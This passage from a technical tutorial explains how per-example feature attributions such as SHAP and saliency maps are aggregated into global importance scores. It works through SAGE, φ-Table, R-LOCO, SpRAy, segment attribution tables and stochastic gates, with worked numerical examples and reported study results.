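Noise can give an irrelevant feature a high score. Conversely, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a model can depend on a feature whose exact SHAP value is zero for every example in the data.

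Their example has two features, and all the data lie on a ring, so some combinations of values never occur. The model's output varies with the first feature along the ring, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it. They found this model with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. They required the SHAP values to be zero on the data and maximised the difference in output between two data points with the same second feature.

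A version with only four data points is small enough to check by hand. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2),$$

where each feature can be −1, 0 or 1. The table shows the output for all nine combinations. Only the four in bold occur in the data, and they are equally common.

| | $x_1 = -1$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
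| $x_2 = -1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |

On the data, the output always equals $x_1$, so $x_1$ should be kept. To compute its SHAP value for the data point $(1, 0)$, we use the dataset as the background. The average output over the dataset is 0.

- If SHAP reveals $x_1 = 1$ first, it fills in $x_2$ from the data, where $x_2$ is 0 half of the time and 1 or −1 a quarter of the time each. The outputs are 1, −3 and −3, which average to −1. So $x_1$ contributes −1.
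- If SHAP reveals $x_2 = 0$ first, it fills in $x_1$, and the average output stays at 0. Revealing $x_1 = 1$ then raises the output to 1. So $x_1$ contributes 1.

The average of −1 and 1 is 0, so $x_1$ gets zero credit. It also gets zero at $(-1, 0)$, for the same reason, and at the other two data points. SHAP assigns all the credit to $x_2$, whose mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5.

The cause is the outputs of −3 at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. These combinations never occur, but SHAP creates them when it fills in $x_2$ independently of $x_1$. Slack and colleagues used a model's outputs on such unrealistic inputs to hide discrimination. A model trained without intent to deceive might also have outputs like these, because training barely constrains them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't show how often this happens in practice.

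### Shuffling the columns

They solve this by also looking at SHAP values outside the data, across the extended support. This is the set of all combinations of values that the features take separately, which is all nine cells in the example. At $(1, 1)$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is −2, which shows that the model depends on $x_1$.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that this always works. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support, the model doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it, and the converse is also true. The proof splits each SHAP value into two parts:

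$$\phi_i = A_i - B_i,$$

where $A_i$ is a weighted average of the predictions with feature $i$ revealed, and $B_i$ is the same kind of average with it hidden. $B_i$ can't depend on the feature's value. If $\phi_i$ is zero everywhere, $A_i$ equals $B_i$ and so can't depend on it either.

The difficult step is getting from $A_i$ back to the model $f$. The averaging that turns $f$ into $A_i$ is reversible because, with $d$ features, $f$ itself has a weight of $1/d$ in the average and the other terms can't cancel it. Reversing the averaging on a function that ignores feature $i$ gives another function that ignores it, so if $A_i$ ignores feature $i$, so does $f$. The argument fails on the ring alone because the reversal needs values from outside the ring.

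In practice, the repair is to shuffle each column of the table separately before running SHAP, so that a row might combine one patient's age with another's blood pressure. The shuffled table then serves as both the background and the examples to explain. In the four-point example, this raises the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5.

A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP on the shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

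$$\text{average of } (f - g)^2 < d^2\varepsilon.$$

The factor $d^2$ makes this guarantee weak. With 10 features and a score of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because a constant prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.25 in squared error. The proof implies a better bound, $d^2$ times the mean *squared* SHAP value, which is 0.01 if every SHAP value is 0.01 in size. Both bounds apply to the average error over shuffled rows, so the error on real rows could be larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the guarantee to KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by regression, by adding a term for estimation error.

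Neither theorem guarantees that a feature with a high score matters on real data. In the example, $x_2$ scores 0.5 before and after shuffling, although the output on the data equals $x_1$, so a model without $x_2$ could reproduce it perfectly. This gap matters because researchers in the scientific studies that Bhattacharjee and colleagues list mostly interpret the top features and are cautious about discarding the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer shuffling as a fix for people who already use SHAP for that purpose.

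Shuffling makes little sense for images. Each pixel would come from a different photograph, so the result would look like television static, and SHAP would explain how the network responds to static. With aligned passport photographs, a faint average face might show through, but without real edges or textures. The guarantee would also be useless. With 50,176 pixels, $d^2$ is about 2.5 billion, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below one ten-billionth for the bound to be informative, and noise alone would produce a far higher score.

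### SAGE

SAGE divides up the model's accuracy instead of its output. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee define the value of a set of features $S$ as the reduction in average error that comes from knowing them:

$$v(S) = \text{error of the average prediction} - \text{error when only } S \text{ is known}.$$

They then apply the Shapley rule to $v$. Features that reduce the error get positive scores, and features that increase it get negative scores.

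A SAGE value is also the signed mean, over all examples, of SHAP values computed for the error instead of the output. Cancellation is appropriate here, because a feature that helps half of the predictions and equally harms the other half adds nothing to accuracy. Averaging also reduces sampling noise. With 10,000 samples and noise of standard deviation 1, each score is typically off by about 0.01. If these errors are independent across pixels, the total for 10,000 irrelevant pixels is typically within about 1 of zero, while 100 relevant pixels with scores of 0.5 each add up to 50.

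The four-point example is a harder test. Suppose the correct label is $x_1$, so the model is always right, and measure the squared error. The result depends on how SAGE fills in the hidden feature:

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, original data | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, shuffled columns | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, realistic stand-ins | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAGE, independent stand-ins | −0.5 | 1 |

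With stand-ins that fit the known feature, SAGE gives all the credit to $x_1$, as it should. With independent stand-ins, knowing only $x_1$ makes the model predict $-x_1$ on average, which is the opposite of the truth, so the one feature that matters appears to do harm. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with realistic stand-ins, but their practical algorithm uses independent ones because realistic ones are hard to sample. They acknowledge that this shifts the scores away from the information in each feature and towards the model's mechanism. (Conditional SHAP, which also uses realistic stand-ins, would get the example right as well, with mean absolute values of 0.5 and 0.)

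On real data, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and checked whether the total importance of a subset predicted how well the new model did. These are the correlations:

| Method | Bank marketing | Bike rentals | Credit | Breast cancer | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Shuffling one feature | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
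| Model with only that feature | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| Retraining without that feature | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

SAGE was best or nearly best every time, but its lead over simple shuffling was at most about 0.003. The comparison didn't include mean absolute SHAP. SAGE had a clearer advantage in choosing pixels for recognising digits, where models retrained on its top-ranked pixels were the most accurate.

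SAGE can also reveal faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted every month by one in the bank's test data, the model's error rose from 0.204 to 0.300 and the month feature's SAGE value dropped sharply. Mean absolute SHAP can't show that a feature has become harmful, because it doesn't use the correct labels.

For the same reason, SAGE can't replace mean absolute SHAP for finding what drives a model's output. Suppose a lender's model adds or subtracts 1 from an otherwise perfect risk score, depending on an irrelevant detail of the applicant's name. The name's mean absolute SHAP value is 1, but its SAGE value under squared error is −1, so an auditor who looked only for high SAGE values would miss the name's effect.

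### φ-Table

Mean absolute SHAP drops the sign, so a ranking doesn't show whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the prediction. There may be no single answer. Suppose a model predicts

$$f = 2(x_1^2 - 1) + x_2,$$

where both features are independent standard normal variables. Mean absolute SHAP is 1.94 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$. But $x_1$ has no overall direction, because very low and very high values both raise the prediction. The best straight-line summary of the model gives $x_1$ a slope of 0 and $x_2$ a slope of 1.

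*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a linear regression to the ranking by mean absolute SHAP. The regression predicts the model's output from the highest-ranked features. For each of these features, the table gives its SHAP score, its slope and a confidence interval. It also gives the regression's fidelity (the share of the variation in the output that it explains) and the stability of the slopes when the regression is fitted to resampled data.

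In 100 runs on synthetic data, the regression always got the sign right for the features that had a true direction. On average, 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. Results varied widely across random forests trained on seven real datasets. For a power plant's output, every selected feature had a clear direction and fidelity was 0.98. For bicycle rentals, 36% of the selected features had confidence intervals that included zero, and fidelity was only 0.40. For California house prices, fidelity was 0.78, but the slopes typically changed by 65% between resamples, so they are not very reliable.

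The selection still depends on mean absolute SHAP and can go wrong in the same ways. In the four-point example, a table with room for one feature would include $x_2$ and leave out $x_1$. But its slope and fidelity would both be 0, so the reader could tell that something important was missing. If the table had room for both features, the regression would recover $f = x_1$ exactly. The confidence intervals don't account for the selection step, so they don't show how easily another feature could have been selected.

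### Keeping several explanations

When a model behaves differently in different parts of the data, no single slope or score can describe it. For example, a model might compute $f = x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $f = -x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative. The average slope for $x_2$ is 0 and the average absolute slope is 1, but a reader can't infer from either number that the model follows two opposite rules.

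*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) introduces a method that keeps a few local explanations instead of averaging them all. Each explanation must be a simple model that can make predictions, such as a linear function fitted around one example. The method tests every simple model on every example, then builds the final set by repeatedly adding the model that improves it most. Improvement can mean lower average error or higher coverage, which is the share of examples that at least one chosen model predicts within a fixed tolerance. For coverage, the method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value for a set of that size. In the example above, it could keep one model with slope 1 and another with slope −1.

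On twelve datasets, about five simple models were often enough to match the original model as closely as 500 local explanations did. On the census data, though, a single linear model had a lower error on new examples than the full set of local ones, but it was within the tolerance for only about 60% of examples. ExplainReduce also doesn't describe where each simple model applies. To explain a new example, Seppäläinen and colleagues used the simple model assigned to the most similar training example, which requires a sensible measure of similarity.

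Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, instead divide the examples into groups and compute importance within each group. They argue that local SHAP values already mix up different regions of the data. One of their models is

$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0,\end{cases}$$

with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. For an example with $x_6 \le 0$, the model doesn't use $x_3$. But SHAP also considers what $x_3$ would add while $x_6$ is still unknown, so $x_3$ gets a SHAP value of $x_3/4$, and $x_1$ gets $3x_1/4$ instead of $x_1$. If $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_3 = 0.9$, the unused feature has the higher value, 0.225 against 0.15. This is a correct answer to SHAP's question, which compares the example with the whole dataset, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which rule the model applied.

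Their method, R-LOCO, trains one extra model per feature, leaving that feature out, and records how much worse each prediction becomes. It then groups examples that depend on similar features and averages these changes within each group. In the example above, R-LOCO correctly identified 97% of the features in use, compared with 41% for SHAP and 50% for a single global score. With a more complicated model that multiplied features together, the figures were 67%, 44% and 50%. Both tests favoured R-LOCO because the models did consist of separate regions. On real data about diabetes, hiding the features that R-LOCO ranked highest damaged predictions more than hiding those chosen by the other methods. On California house prices, R-LOCO was best only for the top three features.

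R-LOCO can still lose the sign of a feature's effect. When the rule switches between $x_2$ and $-x_2$, leaving out a feature increases the squared error equally on both sides, so the method can't separate the two groups. Amoukou and Brunel show that also recording the signed change in the prediction would solve this. Like other methods that retrain without a feature, R-LOCO gives no importance to features that are exact copies of each other. It also needs one extra model per feature, which is manageable for a table with 10 columns but not for an image with 50,176 pixels.

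## Why are heatmaps harder to average than table columns?

Unlike a table column, a pixel position in ordinary photographs has no fixed meaning. The pixel at row 50 and column 80 might show sky in one picture, fur in the next and a car door in a third. Averaging its attributions combines numbers about unrelated things, and the result mostly shows where photographers put their subjects. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average heatmap marked only the centre of the image.

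### A watermark in three places

Suppose a network relies on a watermark of 20 by 20 pixels in images of 224 by 224. Every saliency map gives an attribution of 1 to each watermark pixel and 0.05 to each pixel of an object in the middle, so the watermark is always 20 times as bright as the object. In the average map, its brightness depends on where it appears:

| Position of the watermark | Average attribution where it can appear | Compared with the object |
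|---|---|---|
| Always in the same corner | 1 | 20 times as bright |
| In a random corner | 0.25 | 5 times as bright |
| Anywhere in the image | at most 0.0095 | about a fifth as bright |

The watermark can sit in 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions in the image, and at most 400 of them cover any given pixel. A typical pixel therefore shows the watermark in under 1% of images.

The watermark's total attribution is 400 per image in all three cases, but averaging spreads it over more and more pixels. Adding images doesn't help, because the average still settles at 0.0095. If the user averages absolute values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 adds as much to every pixel as the watermark does.

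### Putting maps on a common scale

Before averaging, researchers often rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$A'_p = \frac{A_p - \min A}{\max A - \min A},$$

where $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$. They do this because many saliency methods have no natural unit. Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, call the units arbitrary. But rescaling also discards the difference between strong and weak evidence. Take two maps with three regions each:

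| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Image B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Average of the original maps | 5 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of the rescaled maps | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Region 3 has a hundredth of region 1's attribution in the original average, but the two are equal after rescaling. Rescaling can also let a single noisy pixel distort a map. If the object has an attribution of 1 and a stray pixel has 10, the object is reduced to 0.1. If a map has negative values, zero no longer means "no influence" after rescaling, because (−1, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5, 1).

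Averaging first and rescaling the result avoids these problems, but then images with large attributions dominate, and the size of a gradient can depend on how confident the network is. With two classes, the gradient of a class's probability $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. That factor is 0.25 when both classes are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. An average of such gradients therefore mostly reflects the images on which the network was least confident.

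Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) point out in *Global Saliency* that attributions are easier to compare between images if they add up to the model's output. SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and the background prediction, so a value of 0.3 is the same amount of output in every image. Attributions from different models may still not be comparable. Pfau and colleagues found that two of their networks had similar distributions of confidence but different distributions of attributions, and they suggest normalising the attributions separately for each model. Using one scale for all of a model's maps would preserve the differences between images.

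### Brain scans

Brain scans are an exception because software can align them. This process, called registration, shifts and stretches each scan to match a standard brain, so a given voxel (a 3D pixel) lies in roughly the same part of the anatomy in everyone. Averaging the maps then makes sense, and researchers do it routinely. Networks that learn one mask for all images also need the images to be aligned.

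Camacho, Wilms and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting macro- and micro-structural brain changes for improved Parkinson’s disease classification*, used registered scans of 611 people with Parkinson's disease and 653 healthy people. Their network classified 80.8% of the test set correctly. They then built a population map, meaning one saliency map for the whole group:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for every person in the test set whom the network classified correctly.
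2. Rescale each map to the range 0 to 1.
3. Average the maps.
4. Remove average values below 0.5.
5. For each region of a brain atlas, calculate the average attribution and the share of the region's volume that remains.

The resulting map highlighted the brainstem and thalamus, among other regions, and gave the most weight to a measure of how strongly water in the tissue moves in one direction.

The threshold favours regions that matter moderately in every patient. A region with a value of 0.55 in every patient stays on the map, while a region with a value of 1 in 40% of patients and 0 in the rest averages 0.4 and disappears. This could hide a real pattern in a disease that affects people differently.

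Camacho and colleagues checked the highlighted regions against those that a feature selection method had chosen for a random forest, and the two sets generally agreed. This supports the view that these regions differ between patients and healthy people, but it doesn't show that the map is faithful to the network or that another training run would give the same map.

Kim and Ye (2020) measured stability in *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*. Their networks predicted a person's sex from brain activity, using 942 scans, each divided into 400 regions. They split the people into ten groups and trained ten networks, each time leaving out one group and computing saliency maps only for that group. They averaged the maps, rescaled the average, and kept the top 20 regions for each sex.

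The map from a single group shared 63.5% of its top regions with the full map for women and 65.5% for men. Two random selections of 20 regions would share 5%. Combining five groups raised the agreement to 92.5% for women and 87.5% for men, but those groups supplied half the data for the full map, which explains some of the agreement. An older saliency method was less stable for women, with 46.5% agreement for one group and 70.0% for five. A population map from about 94 people and one network can therefore differ from the full map in about a third of its top regions, even though the full map includes the same people.

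In the more recent *Explainable 3D CNNs link regional and network level disruption in early Parkinson's*, Moroze, Zikopoulos and Yazdanbakhsh (2025) studied only 100 patients with Parkinson's disease and 100 healthy people. They trained four networks, each on three quarters of the scans, and computed Grad-CAM maps for the remaining quarter. They averaged each map within 414 areas of an atlas. To check stability, they regressed the networks' area averages on one another. All the networks' averages were correlated, but two of the regressions involving the third network had slopes of only about 0.09, and another had a slope of 1.78.

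If the networks' maps have such different scales, pooling them gives some people far more weight than others. A low slope can also mean that two networks' maps assign importance to different areas. Moroze and colleagues considered leaving out the third network, which was also the least accurate, but kept it because its maps related to patients' symptoms in much the same way as the others' did.

They left out 12 patients and 18 healthy people whom the networks had misclassified, because these people's maps resembled those of the wrong class. Excluding them gives a cleaner picture of what the networks associate with each class, but the misclassified cases may be the most useful for finding flaws in the networks.

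Liu, Masurkar and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer’s disease detection from structural MRIs*, scored each brain region by the share of its voxels with a gradient above 0.001, using all 297 scans in their test set without rescaling individual maps. The threshold is a sensible noise floor because it matches the gradient level they saw in the empty space around the brain. However, they used gradients of the class probability, which shrink as the network becomes more confident, so a voxel could fall below the threshold because the diagnosis was easy.

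Aligning the images doesn't fix a poor saliency method. Guo and colleagues averaged the maps of 1,339 registered scans for a network that estimates a person's age. With plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and a combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, most of the attribution fell outside the brain. Four other methods marked plausible regions inside the brain. But these methods either remove the area outside it directly or multiply by the scan's brightness or its difference from another scan, both of which are close to zero outside the brain. Neat outlines are therefore no evidence that a map is faithful, as with the white digits on a black background.

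Guo and colleagues also ran a test with a partly known answer. They enlarged the fluid-filled cavities in 3,027 people's brain scans in proportion to age, and used these scans to train and validate a new network. For 370 other people, they compared the average saliency map with the area they had altered. Integrated gradients matched that area best, and plain gradients did far worse. The network could still have used other signs of age, so attributions elsewhere weren't necessarily mistakes.

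### SpRAy: clustering the maps

Ordinary photographs can't be registered like brains, since there is no standard scene to match them to. One alternative is to sort the maps into groups of similar ones and look at each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues do this with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which has four main steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image of a class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the model and divides it among the inputs at each stage.
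2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to each other, and cluster them.
4. Estimate how many distinct clusters there are, and show them to a person.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the calculation in more detail. A common measure of the similarity between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

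$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. The similarities form a matrix $S$, and the clustering uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ contains the row sums of $S$. If the maps formed three groups with no similarity between groups, this matrix would have three eigenvalues of zero. In practice, a large jump after the third-smallest eigenvalue suggests three clusters.

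Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to photographs of horses from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. The classifier was an older kind of model that isn't a neural network. SpRAy found four strategies:

- recognising the horse and rider
- recognising a source tag (a line of text naming the photograph's source) in upright pictures
- recognising hurdles and other riding equipment
- recognising a source tag in wide pictures

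About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The researchers edited images to confirm that the classifier used it. Removing the tag from horse pictures greatly weakened the prediction, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

SpRAy also found a problem that people had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

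The source tag ended up in two clusters because SpRAy compares maps position by position. Suppose two maps from the earlier watermark example each give 1 to the 400 watermark pixels and 0 to the rest, but the watermark is in different corners. The squared distance between them is 800. Each is also at a squared distance of 800 from a map that gives 1 to 400 pixels of a horse in the middle, so the watermark maps are no more similar to each other than to the horse map. Shrinking the maps helps only if the watermark moves by less than about one cell of the smaller grid. *Less is More* (2024) notes that clustering attribution maps by appearance also can't group the same feature when it points in different directions.

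Delzer and Bender suggest clustering attributions from a deeper layer, where different channels tend to respond to different concepts. This may separate two cues that overlap in the image, such as background texture and a colour tint. But when they used SpRAy to label which images contained a misleading cue, it performed poorly with complex features and when some combinations of cue and class were very rare. Researchers most need those rare combinations, such as a source tag on a picture of something other than a horse, to correct the model.

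### Global Saliency: averaging within one known segment

If users already suspect a particular feature, they can find it in each image and average the attributions there, wherever it is. Pfau and colleagues did this for ink on photographs of skin lesions, which doctors use to mark where to take a biopsy. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel by what it shows, found the ink. For each image, the score is

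$$m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} g_p,$$

where $A$ is the set of ink pixels, $|A|$ is their number and $g_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$. Averaging $m$ over the dataset gives what they call global saliency. In the watermark example, it would be 1 in all three cases.

They also tried scoring each map by the share of its most salient pixels that lie in the ink. This score doesn't change when someone rescales the map, but it depends on how much of the image the ink covers. Ink that covers 10% of an image would contain 10% of the top pixels by chance.

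In the baseline dataset of 12,563 images, the share with ink ranged from 48% for harmless moles to 76% for one kind of precancerous lesion. Pfau and colleagues trained another network on a selection in which every class had ink in 66% of images. The variance of ink saliency between classes fell from 0.007 to 0.003, as one would expect if the network relied less on ink to tell classes apart, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

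Other evidence suggests that the original network did misuse the ink. Its maps gave ink particular weight for melanoma and for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. In a version trained on more images, allowing images with higher ink saliency into the test raised accuracy for these two classes and lowered it for the others. This is consistent with the network treating ink as a sign of the two conditions. When the researchers blanked out everything except the ink, the original network's prediction stayed the same for 52% of images, whereas the network trained on balanced data switched to "other" for 79%. This test is stronger evidence than the saliency scores because it changes the input.

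However, some combinations of saliency method and scoring rule failed when the researchers used ink saliency to predict which images the original network would get wrong. A single score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with, such as the score for the lesion itself.

### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, extend this idea to many segments at once. Their Segment Attribution Tables turn each image into something like a row of a table, with names such as "eyes" and "watermark" in place of pixel positions:

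1. Compute a saliency map for the image.
2. Use a segmentation model to find named parts of the image.
3. Average the attributions within each part, then take the absolute value.
4. Rank the parts from highest to lowest.
5. Combine the results for each name over all images.

Taking the absolute value after averaging lets noise within a part cancel, but positive and negative evidence can cancel too. The average also ignores size. If a watermark of 400 pixels has an average attribution of 1 and a horse's body of 10,000 pixels has 0.1, the watermark scores ten times as high, although the body's total attribution is 2.5 times as large. (The tables also record the total, so users can check both.)

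Many images lack some of the parts, and Hinns and Martens offer two rules for dealing with this. Relative aggregation averages a part's score over only the images where the segmentation model found it. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing part as zero. Suppose the model finds eyes in all of 100 images, with an average score of 0.2, and a watermark in 20, with an average score of 0.5:

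| | Eyes | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Relative aggregation | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Absolute aggregation | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Relative aggregation is better for finding a rare shortcut, while absolute aggregation shows how much a part matters across the dataset as a whole.

Hinns and Martens first examined a standard network, VGG16, on 100 images each of chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. They asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class, edited the lists, and gave them to the segmentation model. For chihuahuas, the face mattered most, especially the eyes. Six saliency methods largely agreed, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading because their main comparison ranked missing parts last. Parts that the segmentation model found more often therefore tended to rank higher, whichever saliency method they used.

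They also tested networks that recognise actions such as climbing and fishing, where the training images usually showed each action in the same setting. The person was the most important segment in only one of the six charts, which covered three actions and two networks. For all three actions, the person scored higher in the network trained on more varied settings.

A more controlled test used pictures of horses and zebras. Hinns and Martens put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures, trained several networks with different shares of watermarked zebras, and computed LRP maps for test pictures that all had watermarks. In one table of relative averages, the watermark scored 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. A pixel-by-pixel average would have divided the watermark's score among four corners.

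The tables showed a clear effect once about 15% of the training zebras had watermarks, while the effect on accuracy was much smaller. Even with watermarks on 25% of them, the networks' accuracy on clean and watermarked pictures differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The gap eventually reached 50 points, when the network classified every watermarked picture as a zebra and every clean one as a horse.

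Clark and colleagues had found that saliency methods can highlight watermarks even when the watermarks were not a useful clue in training. In this test, the watermark's rank rose as it became more common among the training zebras, so the score reflected at least some of what the networks had learned. The test still favoured the method, because the researchers knew about the watermark and included it in the list of parts.

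The table depends on what the segmentation model detects. If the model misses half of the watermarks at random, the relative score stays about the same but the absolute score halves. If it labels a watermark as background, or segments a whole zebra when the network uses only the stripes, both scores can be misleading. SpRAy found the padding around the aeroplane pictures without anyone looking for it, but the table would probably have no entry for padding unless someone had thought to include it. A colour tint over the whole picture has no segment of its own, so even a perfect segmentation model couldn't separate it from the objects it covers.

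## How can a network learn one set of important inputs for the whole dataset?

The methods described so far explain a network after it has learned its task. In training-time selection, the network learns during training which inputs it needs and ignores the rest. This gives one set of inputs for the whole dataset without averaging saliency maps.

The aim is to predict well while using few inputs. Write $s$ for a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per input, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "drop". The goal is then to choose $s$ and the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

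$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i \odot s),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert s\rVert_0,$$

where $L$ measures the error on example $i$, $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in $s$, and $\lVert s\rVert_0$ counts the ones. The number $\lambda$ is the price of keeping an input. Every example has the same $s$. Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, prefer this kind of search to adding up explanations of single predictions, which often disagree with what holds for the whole dataset.

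There are far too many subsets of inputs to find the best one by trying them all. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and there are about $2.5 \times 10^{39}$ ways to choose 20 of them. Abid, Balin and Zou (2019) point out in *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction* that the problem is NP-hard even when the model is a linear regression, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Adding the best input one at a time takes less work, but choosing 50 of 784 pixels this way still means training almost 38,000 networks.

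The lasso, an older shortcut, penalises the sizes of a linear model's weights instead of the number of inputs it uses. It works well for linear models, although it also shrinks the weights of useful inputs. In a neural network, gradient descent with this penalty makes many first-layer weights small but rarely exactly zero, so the user has to pick a threshold below which weights are treated as zero.

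### Stochastic gates

Gradient descent improves a network by following slopes, and a switch that is either on or off has no slope. One could replace each switch with a coin flip and learn the probability of heads, but the estimated slope is then so erratic that a few samples can give it the wrong sign. Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, replaced the coin with a gate that can also be partly open. The gate for input $j$ is

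$$z_j = \max\big(0, \min(1, \mu_j + \varepsilon_j)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The network receives $z_j x_j$ instead of $x_j$. Training adjusts $\mu_j$ along with the network's weights and draws new noise $\varepsilon_j$ at every step, while $\sigma$ stays fixed. Whenever $z_j$ lies between 0 and 1, a small increase in $\mu_j$ increases $z_j$ by the same amount, so gradient descent can adjust $\mu_j$.

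The penalty is the expected number of open gates. A gate is open, at least partly, when $\mu_j + \varepsilon_j > 0$. The probability of this is

$$P(z_j > 0) = P(\varepsilon_j > -\mu_j) = 1 - \Phi(-\mu_j/\sigma) = \Phi(\mu_j/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. The full objective is therefore the average error, over both the data and the noise, plus

$$\lambda \sum_j \Phi(\mu_j/\sigma).$$

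With $\sigma = 0.5$, the value that Yamada and colleagues used, a gate behaves as follows:

| $\mu$ | Closed ($z = 0$) | Partly open | Fully open ($z = 1$) | Chance of being open, $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2% | 48% | 50% | 0.98 |

Every gate starts at $\mu = 0.5$, so at first the network sees a noisy version of nearly all its inputs.

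### A relevant and an irrelevant input

Suppose two independent inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is $y = x_1$. To keep the arithmetic short, we fix the network's weights at 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so it predicts $z_1 x_1$. Its average squared error is the average of $(1 - z_1)^2$.

Two slopes act on each $\mu$. The penalty always pushes it down, with a slope of

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

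which is $0.48\lambda$ at the start. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that is 0.24. The prediction error pushes $\mu_1$ up with a slope of 0.68, because opening the first gate improves the prediction, so $\mu_1$ rises. It doesn't push $\mu_2$ at all, so $\mu_2$ falls.

With a learning rate of 0.1, and averaging over the noise, training goes like this:

| Step | $\mu_1$ (relevant) | Chance that gate 1 is open | $\mu_2$ (irrelevant) | Chance that gate 2 is open |
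|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.5 | 84% |
| 15 | 1.1 | 98% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.3 | over 99% | −0.5 | 16% |
| 75 | 1.7 | over 99% | −1.0 | 2% |

After training, each gate takes the value $\max(0, \min(1, \mu))$, without noise. In this example, the gates are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In real training, the weights change at the same time as the gates. If the network starts with some weight on $x_2$, that input adds error to the predictions, which pushes its gate down faster.

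The choice of $\lambda$ determines which inputs are kept. Keeping $x_1$ adds a penalty of $\lambda$ and removes an average squared error of 1. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty's initial slope would be 0.97, which is larger than the opposing slope of 0.68, so the relevant gate would close too. Users can't tell in advance how many inputs a given $\lambda$ will leave, so they have to try several values.

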